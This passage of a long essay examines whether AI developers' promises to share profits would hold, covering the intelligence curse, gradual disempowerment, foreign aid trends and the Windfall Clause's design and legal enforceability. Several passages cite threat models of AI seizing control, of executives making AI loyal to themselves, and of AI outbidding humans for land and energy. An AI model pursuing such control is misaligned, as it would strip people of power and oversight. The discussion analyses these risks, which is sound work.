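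Drago and Laine's explanation is that Norway had good institutions before it had oil. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who lists a stable democracy since 1905, a capable and mostly honest bureaucracy, working courts and an attentive press. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. By this reasoning, a country has to build the institutions before the windfall arrives. Drago and Laine think few countries are ready, and they note that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row.

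But Norway hasn't faced the situation they fear. About 70% of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, so the state still needs people to work and pay tax. It also needs them to staff the army, the courts and the oil platforms. The people who benefit from the fund also elect the government that manages it. The same is true in Alaska, where residents receive a yearly dividend from the state's oil money. Norway shows that voters can hold on to an enormous windfall for decades while the state still needs them. That is somewhat reassuring for Americans, but not for foreigners hoping for a share of American AI profits, because they can't vote in US elections.

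### When a generous holder has rivals

Drago and Laine write as if those in charge will follow their own interests. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is selfish. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, but mostly because neither can run without people. Workers have received about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumers do about 70% of the spending, so most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. If people no longer took part in production, nothing would automatically keep the economy serving their wants.

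Governments depend on their people for taxes, and on soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or stand aside while a crowd removes the president. They also depend on officials and judges, who use discretion in applying the law. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could take over all this work. Elections might continue, but a government would then lose less than it does now by ignoring the result or reducing people's rights.

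Benefit sharing could make this worse. Suppose a government taxes AI firms and sends everyone a cheque. Its citizens now depend on it for income, while it no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the state has "gained economic leverage over humans". People may hesitate to criticise a government whose payments cover their rent.

They also distinguish two degrees of losing power. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than ever, but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. During relative disempowerment, a holder could pay all the money it had promised while people lost the means to resist if it later stopped paying.

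Much of the pressure in this account comes from competition, because firms and states that keep humans in charge lose ground to those that hand over more decisions to machines. In a later essay of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine cite work by MacInnes and colleagues on how technology limits the kinds of society that can survive. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could fight with it ruled. Iron could arm whole peasant armies, and power and wealth spread out again. If AI gives an advantage to states that spend little on their people, more generous states might have to copy them or lose.

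That pressure depends on how much the holder gives away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rival holders each earn 30% a year on their capital and reinvest all of it. If one starts giving away 1% of its earnings, after twenty years it will be less than 5% smaller than its rival. If it gives away 10%, it will be 37% smaller. Competition is therefore a serious objection to a promise like the landlord's tenth but a weak one to a promise of 1%, except perhaps in an arms race where even the slightest lead is decisive.

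So the rivals that keep a holder in check also make it more expensive for the holder to be generous. A holder without rivals could afford to give away almost anything, but Drago and Laine think it would be reckless to hope for one, because people would have no recourse if that holder or its successor turned out to be corrupt.

### A small share of a very large income

Optimists mostly accept that people might lose their leverage. They argue that supporting everyone could become so cheap that leverage hardly matters.

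Suppose a holder promises $10,000 a year to each of 8 billion people, which would cost $80 trillion a year. A holder with an annual income of $100 trillion would have to give up 80% of it, and might well refuse. With an income of $10,000 trillion, the same promise would take only 0.8%, so even a holder who was a hundred times less generous could still pay.

If human labour loses its value and people keep no other leverage, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Dos Capital*, then any support they receive "is charity". He thinks a very small tax would keep everyone alive and in greater comfort than anyone knows today, provided somebody could enforce it. If a limited group of humans held all the power, he would expect most such groups to share something, but he expects AI systems themselves to end up in control.

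Perhaps only one holder would need to be generous. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander teases well-off Californians who fear ending up in a "permanent underclass". Anthropic's Amodei has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander jokes that the worst they face is a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. If wealth grew enough, one person's 10% could support everybody, even if the other owners gave nothing. But this would depend on that person keeping both his fortune and his resolve, and on no stronger owner stopping him. Alexander is more guarded in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, where he expects less redistribution than today but allows that even a tiny amount, together with private charity, might let the poor "live like kings".

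Abundance makes a promised sum cheap to pay only if the sum is fixed. A landlord who has promised a tenth of his profits still owes a tenth however rich he becomes, and his temptation to keep it grows with the amount. So the argument from abundance gives recipients some reason to expect enough to live on, but much less reason to expect what they were promised.

Some necessities may also stay scarce. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could make entertainment and medicine nearly free while farmland and electricity become more expensive, because machines would use them too. A cheque for $10,000 might then buy less food than it does now. Drago and Laine observe that neither greed nor rivalry has a natural limit. Tensions between the great powers have risen sharply in recent years, even though the world has never been richer.

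Governments might find it easier to tax the people who gain most from advanced AI. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) give two reasons to expect this as long as democracy lasts. First, governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard and start businesses, and this incentive would be unnecessary if machines did everything. Second, voters think inherited or investment income is less deserved than wages.

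Capital can move to avoid taxes. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, who puts all her new money into the second after the first raises its taxes. If she earns 5% a year, the second country will have twice as much of her capital as the first in around a decade. At a return of 100%, which they use to illustrate a rapidly growing economy, this takes no more than a year. Robot factories could go almost anywhere because, unlike today's factories, they would not need skilled workers nearby. A country that attracted enough of them might outgrow the rest of the world combined, and then nobody could punish it for being a tax haven. Trammell and Patel think a global tax on capital would be essential to limit inequality, but they are not hopeful about getting one.

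### Staff, reputation and existing law

*On Owning Galaxies* argues that property and contracts would not survive AI far beyond human ability. Property rights are entries in government databases, and they hold only while someone backs them with force. Owning a great deal of gold did not stop the Spanish from taking it from the Aztecs. A chief executive who had made such an AI loyal to himself would hardly step down because his board had the legal right to dismiss him. Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, worries more about AI that nobody controls. He compares a property claim against it to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

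In a comment on *On Owning Galaxies*, Alexander defends a less dramatic future as one possibility among several. AI companies train their models to follow a written specification. To make the models serve him alone, a chief executive would have to get a change to that specification past the safety staff, the shareholders and the government. He would be risking prison when he could accept a legal fortune instead. Staff have also been hard to command so far. Alexander says that the last two or three alignment teams at OpenAI, whose job was to make its AI behave as intended, criticised its leader, quit and founded competitors. Alexander also thinks the transition to advanced AI may come too quickly for anyone to replace the existing order, so money and law would carry on.

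Other commenters were unconvinced. One replied that Stalin rose by filling key posts with loyal people, and a chief executive has more control over appointments than Stalin did. Another asked whether it would be equally hard for a company as a whole to turn its AI against everyone outside it.

That second question matters more for recipients. Shareholders and staff who would stop their boss from robbing them might not mind if the company kept money it had promised to strangers. Some employees would object on principle, and in late 2026 AI companies still need their employees. If AI takes over the research as well, those employees will lose their leverage for the same reason as everyone else. Similarly, a bad reputation hurts a company only while it needs customers, recruits or permission from regulators. Alexander's argument suggests that a sudden personal seizure of power would be difficult,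 but it gives less reason to expect that a company would be stopped from quietly and legally abandoning its charity.

### Why pensioners get paid

In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Trammell and Ho consider the worry that a basic income would rest on a "fragile equilibrium", with the state still supporting citizens whose labour had become almost worthless. They reply that this may be too fatalistic, since essentially every developed country already makes large payments to elderly, disabled and destitute people, whose labour the economy doesn't value highly.

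They also explain how such payments could last. If one rich man cheats on his taxes, the other taxpayers in effect combine against him, because their taxes fund the courts that make him pay. Each of them keeps paying because the others would combine against him too. The payments can continue without anyone being generous and without the recipients having to work or fight.

But pensioners vote, and a party that stopped their pensions would face their anger at the next election, along with that of workers who expect to retire themselves and don't want to support their parents in the meantime. Many pensioners also paid contributions for decades and see the money as theirs. In the payment rule, L is large for pensioners even though they produce little. Their example shows that people can be paid without working, but it doesn't show what happens to people who can't punish a government that stops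 paying.

Support for disabled and destitute people is a slightly better test of goodwill, since they are fewer and find it harder to organise. But they and their relatives can still vote, and most taxpayers know that they could fall ill or become destitute themselves.

Much therefore depends on whether voting still gives people real power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, takes the hopeful view that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and that politics is therefore the right remedy for most kinds of disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would still vote but their votes would count for less. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation if people deliberately kept some real power widely distributed, but they warn against assuming it will survive by default. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a published reply to Drago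 and Laine, accepts much of their diagnosis and proposes citizens' assemblies chosen by lot. Such assemblies might make better decisions than parliaments, but a holder that could safely ignore a parliament could also ignore an assembly.

Trammell and Ho point out that mutual punishment among the owners of the robots could in theory support people with no vote. If the owners all valued one another's cooperation, and each dealt only with owners who made a yearly gift to the rest of the population, the gifts would continue without any law. But a shock or a new bargain among the owners could end the gifts just as easily, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this arrangement.

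### What rich countries give to people who cannot vote

Foreign aid is a closer example of what people get when they have no vote and little leverage. A patient in Malawi cannot punish the German or American government for closing her clinic.

In 2025 the main donor countries gave $174.3 billion in aid, or 0.26% of their combined national income, according to official figures from the OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries. The United Nations goal is 0.7% (Particle.news, *OECD Says Global Development Aid Plunged 23% in 2025*). Meeting it would have taken about $470 billion. Donors had given 0.34% the year before. Aid fell by 23.1% after inflation, the largest drop in the history of official aid. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, and 25 of the other 33 donors also gave less.

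The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) projects that aid will fall by 6.9% in 2026, after falling by 8.5% in 2024 and 23.3% in 2025, a total fall of about 35% in three years. These figures use a slightly different measure of aid, net of repayments. Aid is projected to be 0.23% of donors' national income in 2026 and 0.21% in 2028. Donors did not have to cut aid. Had they kept giving the same share of their income as in 2025, it would have grown by 1.4% in 2026.

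The poorest recipients lost a large share of their aid. Aid from donor governments to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3% in 2025, and the OECD expected it to fall another 11.6% in 2026. Malawi depends on outside money for about 60% of its health spending, and its health aid was projected to halve between 2024 and 2026. Uganda's was projected to fall by 53.5%, even though the country was fighting an Ebola outbreak when the projections came out.

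Donor governments give about 26 cents in aid for every $100 of national income, which suggests that their goodwill is real but small. The figure may overstate that goodwill, because governments also give aid for strategic reasons. Support for Ukraine, for example, rose from $1 billion in 2021 to $18.6 billion in 2023, after Russia's invasion. But the aid figure leaves out private charity.

Aid's record on stability is mixed. It grew by 38% across the oil shocks of 1973 to 1979 and by 20% during the debt crises of the 1980s, and it rose through the financial crisis of 2008. Despite this record, it then shrank by about a third in three years. The United States accounted for 70% of the fall in 2025. The only earlier three-year decline on record came between 1992 and 1995, just after the Cold War, which suggests that donors had partly been paying for allies they no longer needed. Some donors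 were steadier, and fourteen European Union countries planned small increases for 2026. But the Marshall Islands and Micronesia get most of their aid from the United States alone. People who depended on one or two AI holders would be similarly exposed to a change of leadership.

A far richer world might still treat them better. Donor governments in 2025 were short of money and under pressure to spend more on defence, and the first of these problems, at least, might disappear with great abundance. A simple model suggests what to expect otherwise. Suppose a holder with income Y gives away g, the recipients have nothing else, and the holder chooses g to maximise

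ln(Y − g) + a ln(g)

where a is the weight it puts on the recipients' welfare compared with its own. The logarithms mean that each extra dollar matters less to people who already have many. The best choice is g = aY/(1 + a), so the holder gives the same share at every level of income. A holder with an a of 0.0026 gives 0.26% whether it is rich or unimaginably rich. The share would rise if the holder ran out of things it wanted, and fall if it found costly new ambitions, such as an arms race or the settlement of other planets.

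A tiny share could still be a lot of money. If the donor countries' income grew tenfold and the share they gave fell to 0.08%, aid would come to about $540 billion a year, more than they would give today if they met the UN goal. Recipients would get three times as much money as in 2025, even though donors would be giving less than a third of the share of income they gave that year.

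## The Windfall Clause: a contract to give away extreme profits

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a contract that would bind AI firms in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. If firms signed it while such profits were still a remote possibility, it could offer recipients something firmer than discretionary aid. A clinic in Malawi, for example, gets whatever foreign donors choose to give each year.

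As a rough guide, they defined "extremely large" as a yearly profit of at least 1% of gross world product, the total annual output of the world economy. They found no company in history that had earned that much. They thought such a profit was unlikely but possible, and wrote that they were "not very confident" that firms should adopt the clause at all.

### Who pays, and how much

The contract is between a firm, the *signatory*, and a *distributor*, a separate body that receives the money and spends it for the public good. O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three possible distributors: a panel of experts funding whatever did most for human welfare, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a set of teams using AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. The people meant to benefit would not sign the contract, so they would depend on the distributor to collect the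 money.

The amount the firm owes depends on its pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offered the rates below as an illustration and applied them to a firm that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). They took the size of the economy from an OECD forecast but chose the profit figure only as an example.

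| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Part of the $5 trillion in this bracket | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The firm owes $488.12 billion for the year, a little under 10% of its profit. That is nearly three times what donor governments gave in aid in 2025, even before correcting for inflation. Divided equally among 8 billion people, it comes to about $61 each. The money could pay for a lot of medicine and schooling, but it would replace few people's wages.

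The more a firm earns, the larger the share of its profits it gives away. A firm whose profits equaled a tenth of world output would owe about 18% of them. Its temptation to keep the money would therefore grow even faster than the landlord's.

The firm keeps at least half of each extra dollar before tax, so it never gains by earning less. O'Keefe and colleagues also wanted the total owed to rise smoothly, because a sudden jump would give the firm an obvious moment to try to escape the contract. Moving profits to a subsidiary wouldn't reduce what the firm owed if the contract counted the whole corporate group. Selling the AI to a firm that hadn't signed wouldn't help much either, since the sale price would count as profit.

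Research spending is harder to deal with, because it lowers reported profit. A firm racing its competitors could spend its windfall on the next model and owe very little. O'Keefe and colleagues want to let firms reinvest prudently, but they leave the accounting rules for later.

### Companies past the 0.1% line

O'Keefe and colleagues found that only one company, the state-owned oil producer Saudi Aramco, had 2018 profits above the 0.1% line. Apple, the most profitable technology company, was at about 0.06%.

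Large technology companies have since crossed the clause's profit threshold. World output in 2024 was about $111 trillion, which put the threshold at about $111 billion. Apple reported a pre-tax profit of about $123 billion for its 2024 financial year, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $120 billion for 2024. If Apple had signed the clause with these illustrative rates, it would have owed roughly $120 million, or 0.1% of its profit.

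According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*, even the most profitable company in the world was several hundred billion dollars short of the 1% line in late 2024. The developers whose promises have drawn most attention would owe nothing, since Zuckerman writes of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's "struggle for profitability".

### Why a firm might sign early

A promise to give away about half a trillion dollars a year can be cheap if the firm probably won't have to keep it. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and then owing $488.12 billion every year forever. If future payments are discounted by 10% a year, the promise has a present cost of $649 million, compared with $64.9 billion if the windfall were certain. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave away $447 million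 in that year alone.

The cost of signing rises steeply as the windfall gets closer. By the same method, a firm with an even chance of reaching the same windfall in ten years would give up about $850 billion by signing. O'Keefe and colleagues expected firms to lose interest as a windfall approached, and called their project time-sensitive. The firms that sign may therefore be the ones least likely to have to pay, and O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that a firm's willingness to sign is evidence that it doesn't expect a windfall soon.

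In return, the firm gets goodwill from customers and an advantage in recruiting. AI researchers are scarce, and many would rather work for a company they respect. One study that O'Keefe and colleagues cite found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. These benefits start when the firm signs, decades before any large payment.

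The clause might also protect the firm from governments. A state may hesitate to seize a company that has promised to share its profits, and other countries expecting a share would object if it did. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, tried to protect itself in a similar way in 1946. It had earned huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb and, fearing criticism and nationalisation, offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

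This protection could leave recipients worse off if the promise persuades legislators not to tax the firm. Citizens of the host state would then be swapping a tax that the state can enforce for a contract that a distributor might not be able to enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues say they don't intend the clause to replace taxation, and they suggest that a fair global tax could supersede it, with an independent body judging which taxes qualify. Yet they also list a lower risk of heavy taxes among the reasons for a firm to sign. The swap looks better to a Kenyan, who already gets very little from American taxes.

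### Small payments before large ones

The signatory would give away only 1% of any profit it made between 0.1% and 1% of gross world product, about the share of profit that a typical large American company already gives to charity. O'Keefe and colleagues included this small duty to make the later payments more credible. The firm would get used to paying, and the distributor could get organized and decide how to spend the money while there was still little to fight over. The payments would also be evidence in court that the firm had meant to bind itself, making it harder for the firm to deny this later.

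That legal use is probably the most valuable, because the payments themselves are weak evidence of the firm's character. In the payment rule from earlier, T is tiny at this stage, so even a firm with hardly any goodwill would pay to avoid embarrassment. A signatory exactly at the 1% line owes 0.9% of its profit, and years of paying that on time would not show that it was willing to hand over 20 cents, let alone 50, of every further dollar. A missed payment would be more informative, and recipients would learn of it while courts and legislatures could still act.

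### The case that the promise would bind

American courts often won't enforce a promise to make a gift, because the giver gets nothing in return. O'Keefe and colleagues describe two ways around this. The distributor could agree to do something for the firm, such as publicising its generosity, which would make the clause an ordinary contract. Even without such an exchange, courts tend to favour charities that have relied on a promise.

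The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, gives the example of a donor who promises a university $100,000 in five yearly instalments and dies after paying two. The promise binds the donor's estate because the university continued its fundraising campaign in reliance on it. Courts in California and New York require evidence that someone acted on the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues think setting up a distributor would meet this requirement.

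Shareholders might object that directors have no right to give away so much of the company's money. O'Keefe and colleagues examine this objection mainly under the law of Delaware, where more large American corporations are incorporated than in any other state. Delaware allows corporate gifts, and its courts usually defer to directors who think that generosity will help the business. But a gift has to be "reasonable", and judges look to the tax code for guidance, which lets a company deduct donations of up to 10% of its taxable income. A firm with a large enough windfall would owe more than 10% under the clause.

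O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the directors by what they knew when they signed. They compare the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The options were probably worth a reasonable amount at the time, though $5.3 billion would have been an absurd salary for 2005. By the same reasoning, a clause with an expected cost of $649 million could be a sensible way to buy goodwill, even if it later costs hundreds of billions.

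In Delaware, shareholders also generally have only about three years from the signing of the contract to bring such a claim. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, a shareholder sued in 1990 over a 1986 contract under which the company had hired seven ships for ten years. He argued that every payment was a new wrong, but the court held that any wrong had occurred when the company took on the obligation. A shareholder who waited for the windfall before challenging a Windfall Clause would probably be too late. Even a judge who found that the directors had breached their duty would be reluctant to cancel payments owed to an innocent distributor.

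If O'Keefe and colleagues are right, shareholders would find the clause hard to challenge at first, because its expected cost is low, and the three-year deadline to sue would have passed by the time the company owed large sums. They admit that judges might depart from precedent for such an unusual contract. Their argument also relies on the windfall being improbable, which was easier to maintain in 2020 than it is now. A leading developer that signed today would be making a costlier promise, so its shareholders would have a stronger reason to sue before the deadline. However, Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors probably have more freedom to give profits away than those of an ordinary company.

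O'Keefe and colleagues give only a preliminary view of China, where company law requires firms to "bear social responsibilities" but nobody can enforce that provision. Even in Delaware, a valid contract may do little against a firm powerful enough to defy or outlast the courts.

### A race in which every firm has promised to share

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether rival developers would want to sign. They added the clause to an existing model of a race to build powerful AI. Each firm has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is c − s, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's s is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

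If there is a disaster, every firm gets a payoff of 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how much a firm dislikes seeing a rival win. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

If the firms know one another's capabilities, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. It chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second firm. If e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

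Now suppose that all the firms have pledged a share τ of the prize to good causes. Let d measure how much a firm minds the donation, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If there is no disaster, the payoffs become:

- Winner: 1 − τd
- Each loser: (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)

The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, because much of the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins, so the firms have less reason to cut corners. If d is 0.3, a pledge of 68% of the prize is just enough to raise the leader's safety from 0.4 to 1. Even with that much given away, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.8, because it no longer risks losing everything.

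Firms may also have to decide before they know who is ahead. For two firms with enmity e = 0.5 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster without a clause is 23% and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58. If both pledged the entire prize, neither would have a reason to race recklessly, and each could expect 1 − d. Both therefore do better by signing if d is below about 0.42. More rivals or greater enmity make the race more dangerous, so firms will sign even if they like the donations less. The clause takes effect only once every competitor has joined, so no firm has to hold back alone.

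Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. The leader might wish for a weaker clause but would usually prefer the original to none. This conclusion depends on a close race. As they note, a leader with a big enough lead would choose full safety anyway, so the clause only costs it money. By the model's formulas, the leader is that far ahead 56% of the time in the two-firm example. It would then gain by leaving, unless it valued the donations as much as its own profit.

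Bova and colleagues assume in their model that the winner pays once the windfall arrives. They acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. They argue that firms have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit, but they don't model any of those ways.

The winner would be tempted to default. In the example with a 68% pledge, a firm that had reached the windfall safely would get 1 by keeping everything, instead of about 0.8 by honouring the pledge. If its rivals expected it to default, the pledge would not change their behaviour, and the chance of disaster would return to 60%. The firms have the same difficulty as the landlord, because they would all gain from the promise only if they could believe it.

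### Profits without control

O'Keefe and colleagues say that their clause "distributes windfall profits from AI but does not distribute control of it". They accept that this could worsen the imbalance of power between the firms that own the technology and everyone else. They left control outside the scope of their work because it is a more complex question with its own legal, economic and philosophical issues, but they hoped that discussing profits would be a useful start. Even if the firm paid in shares instead of cash, the shares would carry no votes, which avoids some legal difficulties.

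*The Windfall Clause* calls for the public to have a say in how the money is spent. People might elect some of the distributor's managers, for example, or gain the right to sue over mismanagement. In the 2060 example, a woman in Nairobi might help decide how to spend $488 billion, but the firm alone would decide what AI to build with the $4.5 trillion it kept. The payments could shift power a little, since groups that received them could lobby against the firm, but those groups would then depend on the firm for their money.

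### No signatures so far

No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause by December 2026. O'Keefe and colleagues cited OpenAI's cap on its investors' profits as a precedent, but OpenAI has since dropped the cap.

Anthropic's public benefit fund partly resembles the clause. Slashdot's *Anthropic Announces 'Public Benefit Fund', Committing 5% of Its Shares* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the company may add another 2% of its shares for every 50% rise in its value. But Anthropic can choose whether to add these shares, whereas a signatory to the clause would owe a set amount once its profit passed a threshold. Anthropic also wholly owns the fund, so there is no independent distributor to demand payment. Pollard and Grantham-Philips report that the fund is a limited-liability company, which gives its owner more control than a charitable foundation would and requires less disclosure.

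One clear advantage of the fund is that recipients don't have to wait for a windfall. Investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026, which would make 5% of its shares worth nearly $50 billion.

The clause inspired the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, to begin designing an organisation to receive the money. It was called the Windfall Trust and was much like the distributor of that name in the 2020 proposal. In *Windfall Trust*, a recorded talk from the Foresight Institute, Anna Yelizarova presented it as a fund belonging to all of humanity, which would pay a basic income to the poorest people first and gradually raise the minimum for everyone. By late 2024 the Future of Life Institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

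The Windfall Trust began with a plan to hold companies' voluntary payments, but it now works mainly by advising governments, which can still make companies pay. Its chief executive, Adrian Brown, spent two decades working on government and technology, and CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* describes the organisation as a "policy accelerator". It has published a collection of policy proposals for dealing with job losses and other economic disruption from AI, and Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* announced plans to help individual countries prepare. One of its current concerns is that AI may erode the tax revenue states depend on, according to IACC's *Adrian Brown*, a speaker profile.

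## Whether courts could make a dominant firm pay

If a firm signed the Windfall Clause, earned its $5 trillion and then refused to pay the $488 billion it owed, the distributor would have to sue. Legally, it should win, since the contract is valid and the firm's own accounts show the profit. But it would be suing what O'Keefe and colleagues call "one of the most powerful agents in the world", and they accept that the rule of law might not hold against such a firm. The firm might win cases it ought to lose, find unforeseen gaps in the contract, or bribe and threaten judges, witnesses, police and lawmakers.

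O'Keefe and colleagues suggest some precautions for whoever drafts the contract:

- Choose courts whose orders reach widely and that have a steady record of enforcing them.
- Give the distributor an ownership stake in the firm.
- Make the firm pay the distributor's legal fees.
- Give the distributor any AI that would help the firm in court.

These terms would help against a firm that still obeyed judges. A court in a well-run country can seize whatever the firm keeps there, but if the firm's data centres and bank accounts are elsewhere, the distributor needs help from the state that hosts them. The firm's promises to cover the distributor's legal fees and supply it with AI are in the same contract the distributor is trying to enforce, so a firm ready to break one term could break these too. It could also supply a weaker model than its own lawyers used, and the distributor might not notice.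 Drafters could fix part of this by having the firm pay into a legal fund early, while the sums were small.

In a footnote, O'Keefe and colleagues say that the managers of one possible distributor should ideally live in countries with a strong rule of law and "adequate self-defense forces". But they don't claim that good drafting could ensure that a dominant firm would pay.

### A million to one

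A firm could avoid paying without corrupting anyone if the contract had a loophole. In 2020 the AI researcher Jan Leike argued that a firm facing the clause would have an enormous incentive to find one. If it made $11 trillion in a year, he reckoned, it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for that year alone. The drafters would have done their work long before, and even if they had $10 million, which Leike thought insanely high for such a job, the firm could outspend them by a million to one.

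Leike admitted that he had made up these numbers, but he looked for real cases that were as lopsided. When American states sued the big tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, the companies ended up owing $206 billion over 25 years, and the states' legal fees came to more than $8 billion. For the states to have outspent them by a million to one, the companies would have had to spend only about $8,000 on their defense.

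The "McLibel" case was closer. In 1990 McDonald's sued two people over leaflets that accused it of destroying rainforests and mistreating animals. One earned at most £65 a week in a bar, and the other was an unemployed postal worker. They got no legal aid, so they represented themselves and spent about £30,000 over ten years, while McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars. The defendants lost and were ordered to pay £40,000, although the judge upheld some of their claims and the European Court of Human Rights later found that the trial had been unfair. McDonald's outspent them by less than a thousand to one, and Leike concluded that nobody had tested the legal system at a million to one.

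His $10 trillion is too high for a single year, because a rational firm would spend no more on fighting the payment than it owed. At the illustrative rates, a firm earning $11 trillion in the world economy of 2060 would owe about $1.7 trillion. That is still 170,000 times the drafting budget, and a win that ended the obligation permanently would be worth several times more. But the distributor wouldn't be as poor as the McLibel defendants. A firm at the 1% line in 2060 would already be paying the distributor about $24 billion a year, and the distributor could save some of that for lawyers.

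One reader replied to Leike that legal spending has diminishing returns. Once a firm has hired the best lawyers and gone through all the evidence, another trillion dollars adds little, and the result depends mainly on the facts and the judge. That seems right for an honest court and a clear contract, but it is less reassuring if the firm spends the money on lobbying, or on having AI systems check every possible reading of every clause. Another reader expected such a firm to exist alongside other very rich companies and states, some of which might pay to enforce the clause. But a state already doing well out of AI might have other priorities.

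O'Keefe replied that the worst arrangement would leave a huge number of individuals to claim separately, since they would find it hard to act together. He preferred one recipient or a few, each with enough at stake to sue. He also wanted the firm to cover the legal costs of anyone enforcing the clause, and to accept terms that lenders routinely put into loans, such as rules about its accounts and where it is based. He thought the best option would be to turn the right to payment into a security that investors could trade.

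If the claim were tradable, recipients could sell it to banks and pension funds, which would then bear the loss from a default. These buyers would have the money to sue, and their savers would have votes, much as the English Crown's lenders had influence in Parliament. The recipients would have cash from the sale and would no longer depend on the firm. But investors who doubted that the firm would pay would offer very little for the claim, so the recipients would take the loss when they sold.

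Relying on a single distributor is risky because the firm then has only one body to bribe, frighten or buy off with a small settlement. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow an idea from the legal writer Geoffrey Manne, who proposed giving outsiders a contractual right to sue a charity's managers for neglecting its purpose. Such outsiders could perhaps sue a distributor that was too timid to collect what the firm owes.

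### Suing over money nobody has earned yet

In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, John Bridge studied how the clause would fare in England, where a developer such as Google DeepMind might prefer to be sued. The most serious problem he found was the lack of useful remedies. Bridge was a law student at the time, shelved the project in 2023, and advised anyone drafting a real clause to consult an experienced barrister.

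The distributor's chances in court depend largely on when the firm breaks its promise. If the firm has already earned the windfall and missed a payment, Bridge expects the distributor to have no great difficulty convincing a judge that the loss is real. He worries more about a firm that sells or hides its technology shortly before the windfall arrives, because the distributor would then be suing over profits that did not yet exist.

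English courts usually respond to a broken contract by awarding damages meant to leave the injured side as well off as if the other had kept its word. These damages cover only losses that both sides could have foreseen, when they signed, as "not unlikely" to result from a breach. If the size of the loss depends on future events, the judge estimates the chances and disregards any that amount to "remote speculation". Even the year before a company earns more than 1% of world output, a judge may find the prediction absurd.

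The damages could therefore be far too small. Suppose a firm privately thinks it has an 80% chance of owing $488 billion next year, and it breaks the contract now. A judge who puts the chance at 2% would award about $10 billion for that year, although the expected loss by the firm's own estimate was about $390 billion.

Defending the clause against shareholders' objections depends on the windfall being improbable. A firm that later wanted to escape the clause could use the same argument to show that the distributor's loss was too remote to be compensated. Drafters would have to describe the windfall as unlikely enough for directors to sign but likely enough for a court to award damages.

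The distributor could instead ask for *specific performance*, a court order to do what the contract says rather than pay damages for breaking it. English courts grant this only when damages would be inadequate, and they may think damages are adequate for a promise of money. They won't order it if the distributor gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would force the firm to break a contract with an outsider who acted in good faith.

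That protection for outsiders opens up the escape route that troubled Bridge most:

1. The main shareholder of firm A privately believes that one of its divisions will probably earn a windfall soon.
2. The shareholder gets A to sell the division to firm B, which has never signed the clause.
3. B pays with its own shares, and A passes those shares on to its shareholders.
4. The division earns the windfall, and A's shareholders profit from it through B, but A owes nothing on those profits.

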